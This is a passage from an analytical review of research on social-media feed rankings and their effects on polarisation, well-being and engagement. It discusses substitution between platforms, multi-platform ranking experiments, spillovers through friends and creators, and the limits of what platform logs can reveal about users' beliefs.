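In general, if a user spends $T$ minutes on a feed and moves $m$ of them elsewhere, his exposure after the change is

$$(T - m)\,q_1 + m\,s$$

where $q_1$ is the new hostile share of the feed and $s$ is the hostile share of the place he moves to. For this user, the 10 minutes would have to be 40% hostile to cancel the improvement completely. At 12%, he would have to move 45 of his 60 minutes. Substitution can therefore take away a good part of the benefit without reversing it, and if he spends the 10 minutes gardening, the log's figure of 2 minutes is correct for his whole diet. To know which case applies, researchers need to find out how many minutes people move, where they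 take them, and what they see there.

### Paying people to leave

To answer the first two questions, Goodman's team paid a random half of the participants in each experiment $4 for every hour by which they reduced their time on Facebook or Instagram, for four weeks in June 2023. The other half received a fixed weekly sum. In samples weighted to resemble Meta's users, the incentive cut Facebook use by 56 minutes a day and Instagram use by 35 minutes a day from the second week on.

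The table shows where the lost time went, as percentages. These percentages are diversion ratios like the ones Netflix's researchers calculated for titles, but here they are for minutes.

| Destination | Time lost by Facebook | Time lost by Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Off the phone | 39 | 29 |
| Facebook | – | 13 |
| Instagram | 5 | – |
| Snapchat | 1 | 2 |
| YouTube | 8 | 19 |
| TikTok | 5 | 10 |
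| Web browser | 10 | 18 |
| Games | 14 | 3 |
| Everything else | 18 | 5 |

The other four apps with feeds took up 19% of the time that Facebook lost and 45% of the time that Instagram lost. Suppose the user in the worked example followed these patterns, and only the other feeds contained hostile content. He would spend 1.9 of his 10 minutes on other feeds if he were leaving Facebook and 4.5 if he were leaving Instagram. His total exposure would be 2.2 or 2.5 minutes, respectively, closer to the platform's figure of 2 than to 3.2.

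"Off the phone" is a residual category, so it includes laptop and television use as well as offline activities such as dinner. The figures are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 58% for the 39% figure, and from roughly zero to 59% for Instagram's 29%.

The researchers worked for Meta in an antitrust case brought by the US Federal Trade Commission, though they say Meta didn't fund the paper. Evidence that people leave Facebook for YouTube and games helped Meta's case, because the Commission had defined the market as Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. The results depend partly on choices in the analysis, such as weighting the sample, which lowered the share of Instagram's lost time that went to Facebook from 21% to 13%. There was good reason to weight, since the sample contained too many people who used both, but the difference shows how much a diversion ratio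 depends on who is in the sample.

A bigger problem for judging the effects of a cleaner feed is that these participants left a feed that hadn't changed. Someone who earns $4 an hour for staying away will probably give up the minutes he values least. In Goodman and colleagues' model, the diversion ratios would be the same if Meta drove people away with more advertisements, but this follows from the assumption that the nuisance of advertisements is separate from the value of what people do on the app. Removing hostile posts changes that value. The users who leave may be those who enjoyed the fights, and they may look for them elsewhere.

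Most users don't leave when a feed becomes somewhat less pleasant. Since 2013, Meta has shown no ads to a random group of accounts. Users who saw the normal number of ads spent 2 fewer minutes a day on Facebook than this group, a difference of 9%, and about half a minute less a day on Instagram, a difference of 4%.

### Hiding the posts people might miss

Experiments with browser extensions come closer to the worked example, because they change the content and leave people free to respond. In *Essays on Economics of Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2025) describes an extension that hid toxic posts, meaning those a classifier flagged as rude or disrespectful, from randomly chosen desktop users of Facebook, X and YouTube. Time on Facebook fell by about 10%, and users spent part of the lost time on sites that the extension didn't alter. In a separate survey experiment, he tested whether toxic posts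 attract people without making them better off, and concludes from both experiments that they can.

Paid participants moved much of their time off the phone altogether, while at least some participants who were shown fewer toxic posts went to other websites. The settings may explain part of this difference. At a desk, the nearest alternative to Facebook is another browser tab, and an extension that records browsing can readily detect that switch. The difference may also reflect what people lost, because hiding toxic posts might make people crave them in a way that a payment doesn't.

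A second experiment tested another way people could avoid a filter, which was to view the same platforms unfiltered on their phones. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) followed 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. For users in the treatment group, a browser extension hid any post or comment that a classifier predicted more than about a third of readers would call toxic. The researchers found no shift towards using the platforms on phones, but with a sample this small, they could have missed a shift of a minute or two a day.

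Symptoms of anxiety and depression did rise by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of participants with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Some participants in the control group had a matching proportion of posts removed at random, and their mental health didn't change, so a shorter feed doesn't explain the result.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think that toxic posts often come from people users know, or concern issues that the users' own side cares about. When the extension hides a friend's rant, the user also doesn't learn that the friend is upset. Consistent with this, the effect was larger for people who saw more posts from peers and fewer from big accounts. It was 0.17 standard deviations for people who mainly used Facebook, 0.21 for those who mainly used X, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit,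 where people gather around topics. These subgroups are small, so the exact figures are not very reliable. But if this explanation is right, users can replace angry posts from strangers by going to another platform, but not posts from friends who have no account there.

The hiding experiments are more relevant to what happens when an operator cleans up its feed, although Goodman's study has much more detailed data on where people went. Goodman's monitoring app recorded which apps people used and for how long, but not what they saw in them, so the 12% in the worked example is still a guess.

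### The same news in every feed

Suppose two candidates insult each other in a televised debate. Hostile posts increase by half on Facebook, X and YouTube that week, and the hosts on Juan's car radio get angrier too. His rating of the other party falls by 6 degrees.

An analyst with Facebook's data sees hostile posts increase and warmth fall by 6 degrees, and attributes the whole fall to Facebook. Analysts at X and YouTube do the same with their own data. Their attributions add up to 18 degrees, three times the actual fall. Juan also watched the debate himself and might have reacted just as strongly without any of the feeds.

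Combining the data helps only if the sources sometimes move separately. Otherwise their separate effects aren't identifiable.

A randomised experiment solves this problem because the debate reaches both groups. For example, the thermometer gap between the parties might grow from 40 to 44 degrees in the control group and from 40 to 42.5 in a group with an altered feed. The alteration would then have made the gap 1.5 degrees smaller than it would otherwise have been, though someone who saw only the second group would think it had widened the gap by 2.5 degrees.

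The estimate still depends on the news of the period, because there are more hostile posts for a ranking to move down just before an election than in a quiet month. Researchers can test this by repeating the experiment at another time. The study of toxicity and mental health had one wave during the 2024 campaign and another outside it, and the effects were similar.

### When separate effects don't add up

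Imagine that two feeds, A and B, both carry a rumour that the vote count was rigged, and together they lower Juan's trust in elections by 6 points. The table shows two ways this could have happened.

| Feeds that carry the rumour | Shift if one feed is enough | Shift if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | 6 | 0 |
| Only B | 6 | 0 |
| A and B | 6 | 6 |

In the first case, Juan believes the rumour as soon as he sees it anywhere. If only A or only B removes it, nothing changes, because he still sees it on the other feed. An experimenter who tests each removal separately finds an effect of zero both times, although the feeds together caused a shift of 6.

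In the second case, Juan is sceptical of anything he has seen in only one place. If either A or B removes the rumour, the whole shift of 6 disappears, so their separate effects add up to 12, twice the total shift.

Separate effects add up to the total only when the effect of each feed is the same with and without the other. Writing $v$ for the shift that a set of feeds produces, the interaction between A and B is

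$$v(A,B) - v(A) - v(B) + v(\text{neither})$$

This equals −6 in the first case and +6 in the second. An experiment that alters only one platform can't measure it. For example, the 2020 experiments that altered only Facebook would have found little effect on attitudes if other sources were already enough to produce those attitudes.

Someone who has to divide responsibility, such as a regulator sharing out a fine, might want a rule that always adds up. The Shapley value, from game theory, is one. It imagines the feeds arriving one after the other, notes how much each adds on arrival, and averages over all possible orders. With two feeds, A's share is

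$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A) - v(\text{neither})\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(A,B) - v(B)\right]$$

Feeds A and B each get a share of 3, whether one feed is enough or both are needed. If one is enough, each feed adds 6 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second, for an average of 3. If both are needed, each adds 0 when it comes first and 6 when it comes second, which gives the same average.

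The equal split is fair in that it treats identical feeds identically. But it gives the same result whether A's operator alone can undo the entire shift or none of it. In either case, removing the rumour from A, from B or from both would not change Juan's trust by 3 points.

The shares also depend on which sources are counted and how they are grouped. Suppose one source is enough, and a television station carries the rumour too. Each of the three sources then gets 2 points, so A's share falls by a third even though A has done nothing differently. Or suppose the three sources are Facebook, Instagram and X. Meta's share is 4 points if its two apps count separately and 3 if they count as one source.

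An operator deciding what to do needs to know the effect of changing its own feed while the others stay as they are, while a legislator who can bind every platform needs to know the effect of changing them all, which is 6 in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need four randomly assigned groups, with neither feed changed, only A changed, only B changed, and both changed.

### Three platforms altered together

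In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time, with 9,386 people. Everyone outside the control group received one of the five rankings on whichever of the three sites they used. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers, and the team chose the other two.

When a participant opened a feed on a computer, the browser extension sent roughly the first 50 posts to the team's server, which returned a new selection or order within half a second. The control group's posts also went to the server but came back unchanged, so both groups waited equally long. The table shows each ranking's effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations, and on daily minutes of active use.

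| Ranking | What it changed | Polarisation | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts, mainly with posts that contradict party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
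| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only the second and last rankings reduced polarisation by a statistically significant amount, and the experiment was too small to distinguish between the effects of the five rankings. The pooled reduction was 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.003 to 0.051. The pooled change of 1.5 degrees in the thermometer gap is less certain because its interval just includes zero.

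All five estimates point in the same direction. The researchers picked these five rankings because they had reason to expect good results from them, so the agreement is weak evidence about most alternatives. Stafford, in *Another algorithm is possible*, finds the agreement the most striking result, but goes too far in taking it to suggest that most alternatives would improve on the platforms' own algorithms. The five estimates also share a control group. If its members became more hostile by chance, all five rankings would look better than they are.

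The other results were mostly null. The experiment found no significant change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about how far the other side supports it. The interval for well-being extends less than 0.04 standard deviations on either side of zero, so it is consistent only with tiny effects, while the interval for news knowledge is more than twice as wide. Add News was meant to teach people about the news but had no detectable effect on their knowledge of it.

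Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants' experience of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index based on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of this decline. Moving toxic posts down didn't measurably harm well-being, whereas hiding them in the other experiment did. The two studies used different questionnaires, but the results may also differ because users could still see a friend's toxic post if they scrolled far enough.

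The experiment ran for six months, but its attitude results reflect a shorter period of exposure. The two bridging rankings started on 6 September 2024. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. By the final survey in January, participants had used an altered Facebook feed for between 12 and 19 weeks.

### What the joint design leaves out

An experiment that changes the ranking on three platforms at once avoids some of the problems that other sources cause. A participant who gets bored with Facebook and opens X finds the same kind of ranking there. If hostile posts on any one platform are enough to keep participants angry, this experiment can detect an effect that three single-platform experiments would all miss.

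The study can't show how much each platform contributed to the reduction in polarisation. When the researchers excluded everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the reduction fell to 0.015 standard deviations, which is not statistically significant. X may have mattered most, but the smaller estimate could also be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes the original estimate, or to other differences between people who use X and people who don't.

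Measuring each platform's share of the effect would take a very large experiment. If each platform contributed a third of the effect, or 0.009 standard deviations, researchers would need about 194,000 people per group to detect it, or about 70,000 with a good baseline survey. Stray's team screened over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 to recruit its much smaller sample.

The extension also didn't work on phones. Participants spent about 8.5 minutes a day on the three sites on their computers, while 52% of them said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. For someone at 90 minutes, the experiment altered about 9% of the total. (People are bad at estimating their own screen time, so the true share may be higher.)

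Multiplying the effect by ten would give the result for all social media use only if every minute had the same effect regardless of the others. Suppose one hostile post a day is enough to keep Juan angry, and he sees it on his phone at breakfast. Removing hostile posts from his computer feed alone would not make him less angry, but removing them from both feeds would make him much less angry, so no multiple of the first effect gives the second. Multiplying could also overstate the total effect, if most of the benefit comes from removing the first few hostile posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a summary for general readers, the lead author expects larger effects if a platform adopted the rankings, partly because they would reach phones. That seems likely, but the experiment provides no estimate of how much larger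 the effects would be.

### Did engagement survive?

The paper's title claims less polarisation "without sacrificing engagement". In its pooled figures, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit by 0.20 (about 11%), while time on X rose by 0.32 (about 11%). Stafford objects that engagement fell on two of the three platforms, as it had in earlier studies that replaced engagement-based rankings.

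Time on the three sites combined fell by about 2%, which isn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. But the sites belong to different companies, so a gain at X doesn't offset Meta's loss.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary acknowledges that nobody knows why X gained. Stafford speculates that X had made its feed so infuriating that participants found the alternatives a relief. Another possibility is that some people moved to X when Facebook became less interesting. Facebook time hardly changed among participants who had never used X during the baseline period, which fits that explanation. When the analysis also includes people who had used X for up to five minutes a week, Facebook time falls by about half as much as in the full sample, but time on X doesn't rise, so a move to X can't fully explain the results.

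The pooled time figures may not describe all five rankings. They match the figures for the two bridging rankings alone to within 0.001 minutes, whereas a simple average over all five gives −0.29 minutes for Facebook, −0.12 for Reddit and only +0.13 for X. The match probably results from the statistical model, which compares participants who enrolled on the same date and are the same number of days from the start of treatment. The model starts the control group's count in September, along with the bridging rankings, so participants whose rankings began in October would have almost no control participants to be compared with. The polarisation estimate comes from a simpler model without this problem.

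The best evidence for the claim about engagement comes from the two rankings that significantly reduced polarisation. They changed combined time by −0.06 and −0.03 minutes a day, and neither effect was distinguishable from zero. But the confidence intervals include losses of about 4%, roughly seven times Kuaishou's gain from its second model.

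## Effects that reach beyond the users who were treated

An experiment might give one Facebook user, Juan, a calmer feed while his cousin keeps the old one. The cousin still writes whatever the old ranking promotes and repeats it at dinner. If Facebook gave everyone the calmer feed, the cousin might change too, and that could affect Juan more than the change to his own feed. An experiment that changes only Juan's feed would miss this effect.

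### One person's feed and everyone's

Write $Y(\text{own}, \text{others})$ for a user's average attitude, given his own ranking and other people's, with $N$ for a new ranking and $O$ for the old one. The individual effect is the change when one user switches and nobody else does. The collective effect is the change when everybody switches:

$$\underbrace{Y(N,N) - Y(O,O)}_{\text{collective}} = \underbrace{[Y(N,O) - Y(O,O)]}_{\text{individual}} + \underbrace{[Y(N,N) - Y(N,O)]}_{\text{from others' switching}}$$

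In an ordinary experiment, treated and control users have the same kinds of friends and read the same creators, so whatever other people's feeds do to one group, they also do to the other, and the comparison cancels it out. That is an advantage when the shared influence is an outside event, such as a televised debate, but a drawback when the ranking itself produced it. (Statisticians speak of interference when one user's treatment changes another user's outcome.)

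Suppose 10 of every 100 published posts are hostile, and so are 10 of every 100 posts in Juan's feed. A new ranking slightly favours hostile posts, making their share of a feed 1.1 times their share of published posts. Each extra hostile post per 100 makes a reader 0.2 degrees colder towards the other party. If only Juan switches to the new ranking, he sees 11 hostile posts per 100 and becomes 0.2 degrees colder. With a standard deviation of 25 degrees, an experiment would need about 245,000 people per group to detect that change. If everyone switches, authors notice that hostile posts reach more people and write more of them, until 20 of every 100 published posts are hostile. Juan then sees 22 per 100 and becomes 2.4 degrees colder.

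Treating more people doesn't solve the problem. If the operator switches half its users and authors respond half as strongly, 15 posts in 100 are hostile. Treated users see 16.5 hostile posts per 100 and control users see 15, so the measured effect is 0.3 degrees. But the control users have also cooled by a full degree, and comparing the two groups leaves out that change.

A ranking can also have an effect when one user has it but none when everyone does. Suppose a ranking detects hostile posts by their wording and hides half of them. If only Juan has it, he sees 5 instead of 10 and warms by one degree. If everyone has it, authors who want an audience switch to a kind of sarcasm that the software doesn't detect, and Juan soon sees 10 again, so the collective effect is zero. Integrity Institute's *Ranked Feeds and the Harms They Pose* describes a similar "gravity well" problem, in which users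 will find a way around each specific restriction as long as the platform promotes whatever maximises engagement. The evidence for this is testimony from people who have worked on platform safety, without measurements.

X's community notes, which attach crowd-written fact-checks to posts, are a real case where an effect shrinks at scale. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* reports that the notes had a large effect in experiments, but that a model fitted to data from the 2020 US election predicted they would hardly change overall exposure to misinformation. The effect shrinks because posts by influential accounts spread widely before a note appears, and many never get one, rather than because authors adapt. A test that shows people posts with and without notes would miss this shortfall too.

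The same paper predicts that experiments on individuals will understate collective effects more often than they overstate them. That seems likely for sharing, because one person's sharing encourages others to share, but it is less obvious for rankings that content authors have a reason to evade.

### What friends pass on

The best-known example of spillover comes from a nationwide Facebook experiment in the United States, in which a message let users announce that they had voted and see how many others had. According to the estimates in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, the message produced 60,000 extra votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends. The total is more than five times the direct effect. But the treatment was a message rather than a ranking, and voting is easy for friends to copy, so the ratio probably doesn't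 apply to feeds in general.

In the 2020 Meta experiments, friends' sharing weakened the treatment. Like users in Twitter's chronological control group, participants still saw posts that their friends had found in ranked feeds and reshared.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Estimation of Share-Induced Engagement with Flywheel Effects*, tried to correct for spillovers of this kind on a large social network. In simplified form, their correction uses

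$$\text{shared views per user} = \frac{\mu}{1-q}$$

where $\mu$ is the number of views that follow directly when a user shares things he found himself, and $q$ is the number of further views that each shared view leads to. If $\mu$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.2, each user accounts for 1.25 shared views. Suppose a better share button raises $\mu$ to 1.05 and $q$ to 0.22. The result is 1.35, an increase of about 8%, although the first round of sharing grew by only 5%.

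The researchers applied the method to a redesigned interface meant to encourage sharing. An ordinary comparison of the two groups found a 0.293% increase in engagement from sharing, which was not statistically significant. The adjusted estimate was 0.548%, which was significant. The reported P values imply a margin of error of nearly 0.4 percentage points for each figure, so it isn't certain that spillovers doubled the effect. The theory behind the adjustment assumes that every user in a group passes things on at the same rate, though the method did well in simulations that broke this assumption. The platform launched the new design for everyone. The paper says that a before-and-after comparison of outcomes supported the decision, but gives no figures.

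### Norms and retraining

A user who dislikes insults may still write them if he thinks everyone on his side does. Making only his feed calmer changes his impression of how other people behave, but not their behaviour. If the platform made everyone's feed calmer, people could start to behave differently because fewer of them would think that their side expects insults.

*We're getting the social media crisis wrong*, a blog post on democratic theory, makes the broader claim that social media does its main harm by distorting publics' collective understandings, rather than by leading individuals to believe false things. An experiment that measures each person's beliefs separately could easily miss this harm. The post includes a warning to be sceptical of its argument, which relies on social theory and a reading of current events. Norms are also the route with the least experimental evidence.

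Users also affect each other through the recommender, because the model that ranks each person's feed is trained on everyone's clicks. If treated users start watching more cookery videos, retraining can put more cookery videos in the control group's feeds as well. Retraining can also prolong an effect. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, 2026) found this on a short-video platform, where changes in use persisted for weeks after a campaign had ended.

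Zheng and Zhao (2025), who work at the games platform Roblox, describe the problem in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*. When 1% of users get a new policy, the new model still learns mostly from data that the old policy generated, and a video that only the new policy favours may never reach enough people to catch on. They define the bias as the effect in the test minus the effect of a full launch, and expect it usually to favour the existing policy. In their own tests, changes to the ranking objective brought small gains before launch and consistently larger ones afterwards.

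### One user leaves TikTok, or all of them do

A law was about to ban TikTok in the United States from 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, so American users had good reason to think about what would happen if everyone left at once. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) used the uncertainty about the ban to compare one user leaving with all users leaving. Between 6 and 9 January, they recruited 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27, who on average put the chance of a ban at 46%.

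The researchers randomly assigned each participant one other app (Instagram, YouTube or Snapchat) and asked how much they would have to be paid to give it up for four weeks. Participants answered for three situations: TikTok stays available, TikTok stays available but the participant is paid to leave it, and the ban takes effect. One in ten could receive a real offer. A computer drew the amount at random, and participants got the deal only if it exceeded the price they had named, so they had no reason to misstate their price.

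The table shows the percentage of participants who valued the app more in one situation than in another, minus the percentage who valued it less.

| App | Leaving alone, compared with no ban | Ban, compared with no ban | Ban, compared with leaving alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 13.9 | 48.1 | 25.0 |
| YouTube | 24.4 | 41.8 | 16.0 |
| Snapchat | −0.7 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

Leaving TikTok individually had no net effect on people's Snapchat use, but a ban clearly did. People use Snapchat mostly to message friends, and one person leaving TikTok doesn't make their friends leave too. In a further survey of 601 users in March 2026, 58.8% of those asked about Snapchat said that their friends moving there would matter most after a ban. Of those asked about YouTube, 60.5% said that creators moving there would matter most.

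The study measures how much people value access to apps, not what they believe or what they would have seen after a ban. TikTok was unavailable for only about 14 hours, so the answers also depend on participants' guesses about what friends and creators would do. Still, the same people gave different answers about leaving alone and leaving together, so the substitution figures from Goodman's study, which describe someone who leaves Facebook while his friends stay, may not apply to a law that makes everybody leave. Under such a law, people might spend more of that time on other social apps.

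Bursztyn and colleagues looked for such a shift in actual use. In late 2024, 808 University of Chicago undergraduates joined a two-week challenge to limit their use of TikTok and Instagram to a combined hour a day. Among the 106 with usable data, time on the two apps fell by 31.7 minutes a day and time on other social apps rose by 27.3 minutes, or 86% of the reduction. In earlier studies of people who left an app individually, the corresponding figure was between 9% and 41%.

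The 86% is probably too high. The challenge had no control group, and the increases across all types of app add up to 44.5 minutes, well over the 31.7 that students saved. Something other than the time limit was probably raising their phone use in those weeks. (Bursztyn also founded the company that ran the challenge, as the paper discloses.)

### Selection without persuasion

Most research on feeds examines whether ranking changes the people who read posts. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that this overlooks the people who write them. Ranking gives some messages more reach than others, and people who post learn which ones spread. This gradually changes the supply of messages for everyone. Clementson calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". Readers' clicks are enough to drive this selection, even if no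 reader changes their mind. Ranking can therefore greatly change what people publish even when studies find weak or mixed effects on short-term persuasion, as they did for Facebook in 2020 and for X.

The logic is sound. As in the hostile-posts example, treated and control users draw on the same pool, so comparing them can't reveal a change in it. But the experiments would have given the same results if ranking had never changed the pool, so they don't support Clementson's claim either.

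Weak persuasion also limits how much a change in the supply of posts can change beliefs. If 12 extra hostile posts per 100 have no effect on one reader, they won't affect a million readers simply because everyone sees them. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports an experiment that cut exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months and had no measurable effect on their beliefs. Anyone who blames the supply of misinformation for false beliefs therefore needs to propose another mechanism, such as conversations between users or exposure over many years. Clementson's argument is stronger as a claim about what gets published than about what people believe, and what gets published can matter even to people who never use a ranked feed.

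### Evidence that creators adapt

Creators have a motive to adapt to the ranking, since views bring money and influence. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models an operator that uses attention to reward effort. In the model, it can make sense to show some viewers videos that aren't worth their time, because the larger audience encourages creators to make better videos, which other viewers enjoy. This explains why an operator might want to steer creators, but it doesn't measure how strongly real creators respond.

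In the best-known measurement, American politicians' incivility on Twitter rose by 23%. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* cites the study, which attributed the rise partly to the positive feedback that uncivil tweets received. This fits Clementson's account, but nobody randomised the feedback, and politics may have become nastier for other reasons. Insults would also have received likes in a chronological feed, so even if politicians did learn from feedback, it isn't clear how much ranking contributed.

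Zheng and Zhao report that Roblox introduced a new thumbnail format in two phases. Tests before each launch found no significant effect, but analyses afterwards found an improvement. Creators had updated their thumbnails to suit the new format after its first release, which may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the recommender gave more exposure to items that looked good in the new format. The paper doesn't separate the two explanations or give the size of the improvement, and the change was to the display, not the ranking.

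Creators probably respond to the ranking at least somewhat. The size of their response is still largely unknown, because none of this evidence comes from an experiment that gave creators different rankings and recorded what they made next.

### Treating whole communities

To measure a collective effect, researchers need to change the feeds of people who influence each other. One method is graph cluster randomisation, which divides the network into communities with many friendships inside them and few between them, then randomly assigns each community to one ranking. A user and most of their friends therefore get the same ranking.

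This takes a much larger sample. Members of a community resemble each other and live through the same local events, so a thousand of them provide less information than a thousand strangers. The required sample grows by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\,r$$

where $m$ is the number of people in each community and $r$ is the correlation between members' answers. With communities of 1,000 and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 11. Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations then takes about 190,000 people per group instead of 17,400. Smaller communities would reduce the factor, but more friendships would cross their borders and carry the treatment into the control group.

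*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* points out that social media companies have long tested their products by randomising groups of users, while the academics who worked with Meta on political effects randomised individuals. Other researchers have randomised whole Reddit communities and municipalities.

Even a whole town may be too small to show how creators respond. If 2% of a national commentator's audience lives in the treated towns, she has little reason to write differently for them. Randomising by country or language would capture more of her response, but there are few countries or languages to randomise, and they differ in many other ways. An operator can also randomise both creators and viewers, so that the new ranking applies to some creators' posts when they are shown to some viewers. This helps separate effects on creators from effects on viewers,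 but a creator whose audience is split between two rankings feels only part of the new incentive.

Zheng and Zhao recommend a cheaper option: introduce a policy in stages, including one in which half of all users have it, and check whether the effect grows. Operators often launch changes gradually anyway. In the example with hostile posts, however, the measured effect would grow only from 0.2 to 0.3 degrees. The operator would have to notice that the control group had cooled by a degree, and then rule out the news as the cause. Zheng and Zhao also suggest training each group's model only on that group's data. This would stop the groups from affecting each other through retraining, but large platforms may find it too expensive.

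Researchers outside the platform companies have fewer options. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide to experiments with browser extensions, acknowledges that the extensions can't be used for designs that change whole groups' feeds together. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) proposes working on open platforms, where researchers don't depend on a company for access. Researchers could treat whole communities there, but creators who earn their living on YouTube or TikTok would have little reason to adapt to the ranking on a much smaller site.

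## Which effects can be observed, and by whom

People who say that nobody can observe a recommender's effects may mean any of three things. The platform's records may not show what users believe. The records may be complete but consistent with effects of several different sizes. Or good records may exist that the person asking can't access. These problems need different remedies. A law that opened Facebook's logs to every researcher in Europe would address the third problem but not the first, because the logs don't record what users believe.

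### Two users with the same clicks

Juan thinks the election count was honest, and his cousin thinks it was rigged. In the week after the vote, both open the same 12 posts about a recount and spend the same time on each, Juan because he doubts the claims and his cousin because he enjoys them. Facebook's log has identical records for both of them, so it doesn't show that they hold opposite beliefs.

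In control theory, a system is observable if its inputs and outputs over time are enough to work out its hidden state. For linear systems, engineers can check this with a matrix calculation. A very simple model of Juan is not observable. Let his belief $b$ run from −1, certain that the vote count was rigged, to 1, certain that it was honest, and suppose he opens $20|b|$ election posts a week. At 0.6 he opens 12, and so does his cousin at −0.6. If a new ranking moved Juan from 0.6 to −0.6, he would have changed sides but would still open 12 posts a week. If it moved him from 0.6 to 0.3, he would open six and look like someone who was losing interest in politics. Ten years of these clicks would reveal which side he was on no better than a week of them, because the number of posts he opens depends only on how certain he is.

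A different output might distinguish the two men. If Facebook shows both of them a petition for a recount, the cousin signs it and Juan doesn't. What can be observed therefore depends on what the platform shows as well as what it records, and an operator whose recommender never shows the petition can't learn from their responses to it.

Operators can also survey some users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers from their behaviour. The model may work well on average, but it can't distinguish Juan's belief from his cousin's, because the two have the same recorded behaviour.

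### What a reply on X means

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested how well people's behaviour on X reflects what they care about. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American users, who stated their values and installed a browser extension. The extension collected each person's ranked feed and the posts by accounts they followed. A language model scored the posts for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and societal security.

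The researchers then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with other rankings, such as one based on how strongly X's algorithm favoured posts expressing each value. A correlation of 1 means two rankings agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the average correlations with people's stated values.

| Compared with stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
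|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation between people's values and all posts by the accounts they followed was 0.30, with no difference between the parties. Among those posts, the algorithm tended to favour ones that fitted people's values less well. A replication found the same tendency for Democrats (−0.20) but a slightly positive figure for Republicans (0.04).

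Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies may explain the mismatch. A Democrat sees a post she objects to and replies to say so. X has weighted predicted replies far more heavily than predicted likes, so her reply brings her more posts of the same kind, and she objects to those too. At each step, the software correctly predicts that she will reply, so an engineer who checks only whether the predictions come true will find nothing wrong.

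The explanation is plausible but has little data behind it. In the 24 hours after the extension collected the feeds, it recorded 31,536 views by 1,023 participants, but the analysis included only 961 likes, reposts and replies, from 149 people. Replies made up 6.8% of engagement, which would be about 65. With so few, the researchers presumably had to pool them across users, so the correlations don't establish that any particular Democrat was replying to posts she disagreed with. The correlation of −0.07 is also so close to zero that a reply seems to reveal almost nothing about someone's values.

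The gap between the parties could also arise without the algorithm misreading any replies. If the algorithm learns from everyone's reactions, it will favour whatever is popular on X as a whole, and the study found that the platform's total engagement fitted Republicans' values better than Democrats'. Democrats would then see posts they dislike even if they never replied to one. Epstein and colleagues say their explanation still needs a causal test with more data.

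Stanford HAI, an AI institute that helped fund the study, goes further in its summary than the paper supports. It claims that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but most of the engagement was likes and reposts, which went to posts that fitted people's values.

Time spent on a platform can also be a misleading measure of what users prefer. Twitter's internal tests had found that engagement-based ranking made people stay longer. But according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, users only slightly preferred the tweets this ranking chose to those in their chronological timelines, and they were less likely to prefer the political tweets it chose.

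When operators ask people what they want, the answer depends on the question. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted to read with others based on what they ideally wanted to read. People found the first kind more tempting and enjoyed the reading more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. An operator would therefore have chosen the first algorithm if it had asked only about enjoyment, and the second if it had asked about time well spent.

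### When the recommendations follow the viewing

Even if every relevant fact is on record, the size of an effect may remain unknown. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner studied this problem for an auditor who has a platform's records but can't run an experiment. Cheng and colleagues describe the user and the platform with two equations:

$$\text{viewing}_t = f(\text{viewing}_{t-1}) + g(\text{recommendations}_{t-1}) + \text{shock}_t$$

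$$\text{recommendations}_t = h(\text{viewing}_t) + r(\text{recommendations}_{t-1})$$

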